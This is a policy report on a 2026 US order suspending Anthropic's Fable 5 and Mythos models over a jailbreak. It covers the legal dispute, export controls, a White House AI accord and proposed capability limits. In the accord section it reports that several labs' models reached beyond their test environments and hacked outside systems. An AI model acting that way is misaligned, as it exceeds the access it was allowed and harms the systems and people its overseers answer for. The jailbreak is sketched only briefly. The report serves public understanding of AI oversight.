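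Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, which they said gave users information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak in a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models, but the order that followed applied only to Anthropic's.

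The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bessent told him this was "a bad decision", according to a Politico story cited in Kahn's *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed government approval before it made either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. It faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for all customers. Its less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

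Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but they disclosed no specific threat. One official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Others said Amodei had not made himself available. Anthropic denied this and said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call.

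Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had also given access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

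### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

Export controls restrict giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Lutnick's letter did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, but it amounted to an order to withdraw the model because of how the government defines an export and how little Anthropic knew about its users.

Under the "deemed export" standard, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, so a German engineer in Seattle is treated like a customer in Berlin. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to check each user's nationality, and it said it had no reliable way to do that in real time. Customers had also built the models into their own software, where a request might come from any employee or contractor. Anthropic had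 to comply immediately and faced criminal penalties if it didn't, so the safe course was to turn the models off for everyone.

Smith believed that officials had wanted this result. He told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that they had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and, when the company refused, used export controls to remove the model "both domestically and internationally".

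If he is right, the method may not work again. Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply with the same order by cutting off foreigners, while Americans kept access to a model that officials considered dangerous.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. American courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

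### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's guardrails. Customers regained access to Fable the next day.

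In return, Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls set out these terms, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*. His department negotiated them privately and did not publish the kind of explanation that accompanies many of its restrictions. The agreement thus gave officials some say over Anthropic's future models, a power Congress had never voted to give them.

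### What Anthropic accepted and what it disputed

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. It called the order a "legal directive" and said it was complying.

Anthropic then disputed the evidence. It said officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic added that before the launch, its own staff, outside testers and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities.

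Anthropic also rejected the standard behind the order. It suspected that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, applying that standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

Despite the dispute, Anthropic agreed that officials "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", provided they acted under a statute and the process was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It believed the order met none of these conditions. "Block" could mean only stopping a release in advance or also recalling a model already in use, and Anthropic did not say which it would accept.

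Anthropic noted that it had said this publicly before, but its 2024 letters on California's SB 1047 accepted state action before any harm only against imminent catastrophic risks. The 2026 wording goes further, since blocking an unsafe deployment means acting before the harm. Its conditions address a worry Anthropic also had in 2024, that officials might act on weak technical judgement. The company thought the June order had shown this worry was justified.

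Anthropic had a lot to lose when it wrote this, because it had just filed for a stock-market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. But more than 100 outside cybersecurity experts supported its reading of the jailbreak in an open letter. They argued that the technique exposed no capability that other models lacked, and that defenders need models that can scan code for flaws.

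### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that safeguards made Fable acceptable. Officials then learned of a hole in the safeguards, and the company would not withdraw the model while they investigated. Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps likening its product to a weapon should expect a government to believe it. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he wrote, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). A shutdown can also be reversed if it proves to be a mistake, and this one was lifted after 19 days, while the damage from a successful attack on a bank or a power grid may not be reversible.

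This argument is weaker if Anthropic and the open letter were right about the other models. In that case, an attacker who lost Fable could have switched to GPT-5.5 the same evening, and the order would have removed little danger while taking a tool away from defenders. Jassy's warning about every lab's models supports the same conclusion. Officials could reply that Mythos was more capable than its rivals, so a wider breach of Fable's safeguards would have been worse. Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell how close the Amazon technique came to such a breach.

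The Atlantic Council's critique focuses on procedure. Export controls normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but this order suspended a whole model for a whole class of people. The critique recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria for restricting a deployed model: which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal. In an emergency, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

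The time limit would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were back before it would have expired. The written finding matters more, but the standard it sets may be too strict. In June officials feared attacks that had not happened yet, and a government that must show ongoing harm cannot act to prevent the first attack. A finding of serious and imminent risk would suit the purpose better and would be close to the exception Anthropic accepted in 2024.

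Gary Marcus had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that could "call things back", but he thought this recall made little sense. He wrote that it might send Chinese-born researchers at American labs home and would make investors doubt that American AI companies were safe investments.

### OpenAI delays a model, and Smith asks for better tools

On 26 June, the day the government relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only partners vetted by officials had early access. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" to the new models after talks with the government, according to Nusca's *The problem with U.S. AI policy* (2026).

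OpenAI agreed to the delay without an order, so no official had to find a legal basis for it. Altman had opposed mandatory approval in his 2025 testimony. OpenAI had just watched a competitor refuse a request and lose its two best models within hours, though it could still say that it had only agreed to a request. By mid-June, Altman had not commented publicly on Anthropic's dispute, although he sat beside President Trump at the G7 summit that month, with Amodei across the table.

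The government's policy was formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to design a framework under which companies could share their most advanced models before release, and expressly avoided a licensing system. In August the administration announced that the framework was finished but did not disclose its contents, Fortune (2026) reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent edits. Five Democratic senators, citing the June directive, complained of an "unpredictable approach" to overseeing frontier models. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

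Smith's interview with Nolan appeared on the day GPT-5.6 went on general release. Smith thought the government had information suggesting an urgent cybersecurity risk and was "right to act" on it. But he said the government "only had one regulatory tool it could use" and that companies could not plan under "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He wanted light but sufficient regulation, with frontier models assessed before release.

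This is the closest Smith has come to asking for the government to be able to withdraw a model, a power Microsoft left out of its licensing chapter in 2023. But he did not describe the missing tool. Companies would control the emergency brake he called for in October, and the government testing he wanted alongside it would happen before release. Neither would have given officials a better way to deal with Fable, which was already on sale.

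Smith also had to reassure customers. European politicians had taken the order as proof that their countries relied too much on American technology, and one French politician compared it to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith said the order was an attempt to stop everyone's access, and that they had misread it as an attack on foreigners. But he conceded that people abroad would not buy American services without "certainty of supply". Clear rules on withdrawal would help Microsoft sell its cloud services, though that doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

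### The White House accord

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In principle, the proposal was close to what Anthropic had asked for in June, but the White House chose a voluntary commitment instead.

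On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with six executives:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI

Microsoft did not sign the accord, although Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* (2026) reported that Nadella attended. Amazon also attended without signing, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. Reports credited Zuckerberg with drafting the text. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft's Smith called the accord a good step but insufficient.

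*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and try to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and so would an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The clause on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

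Under these terms an auditor can report a failure but cannot stop a model. The accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Codifying them would make audits and board oversight mandatory, but lawmakers would still have to add a power to withdraw a model.

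The signatories and the White House understood it differently. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was still under discussion. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and longtime critic of Anthropic, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

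News about OpenAI that week supported both views. The company had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and Altman told CNBC that pacing its progress included "sometimes not training a model". A company can evidently hold back a model when it wants to. But on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

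Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory reviews. Ted Cruz objected, and under that procedure one objection is enough to block a bill, as Belmore explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The defeat is therefore weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Warner promised to keep trying, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

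### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

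Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success at tasks. This training can make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

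Under OpenAI's proposal, the labs would set the limits by agreement and enforce them on themselves and each other. A lab that believed a rival was cheating could protest or leave the agreement, but it could not switch off the rival's model. Kaplan objected to the yardstick, and his offer to collaborate would also depend on the labs' consent. Anthropic's stated position on outside enforcement is still the one it took in June, that the government should block unsafe deployments under a statute that Congress would first have to pass.
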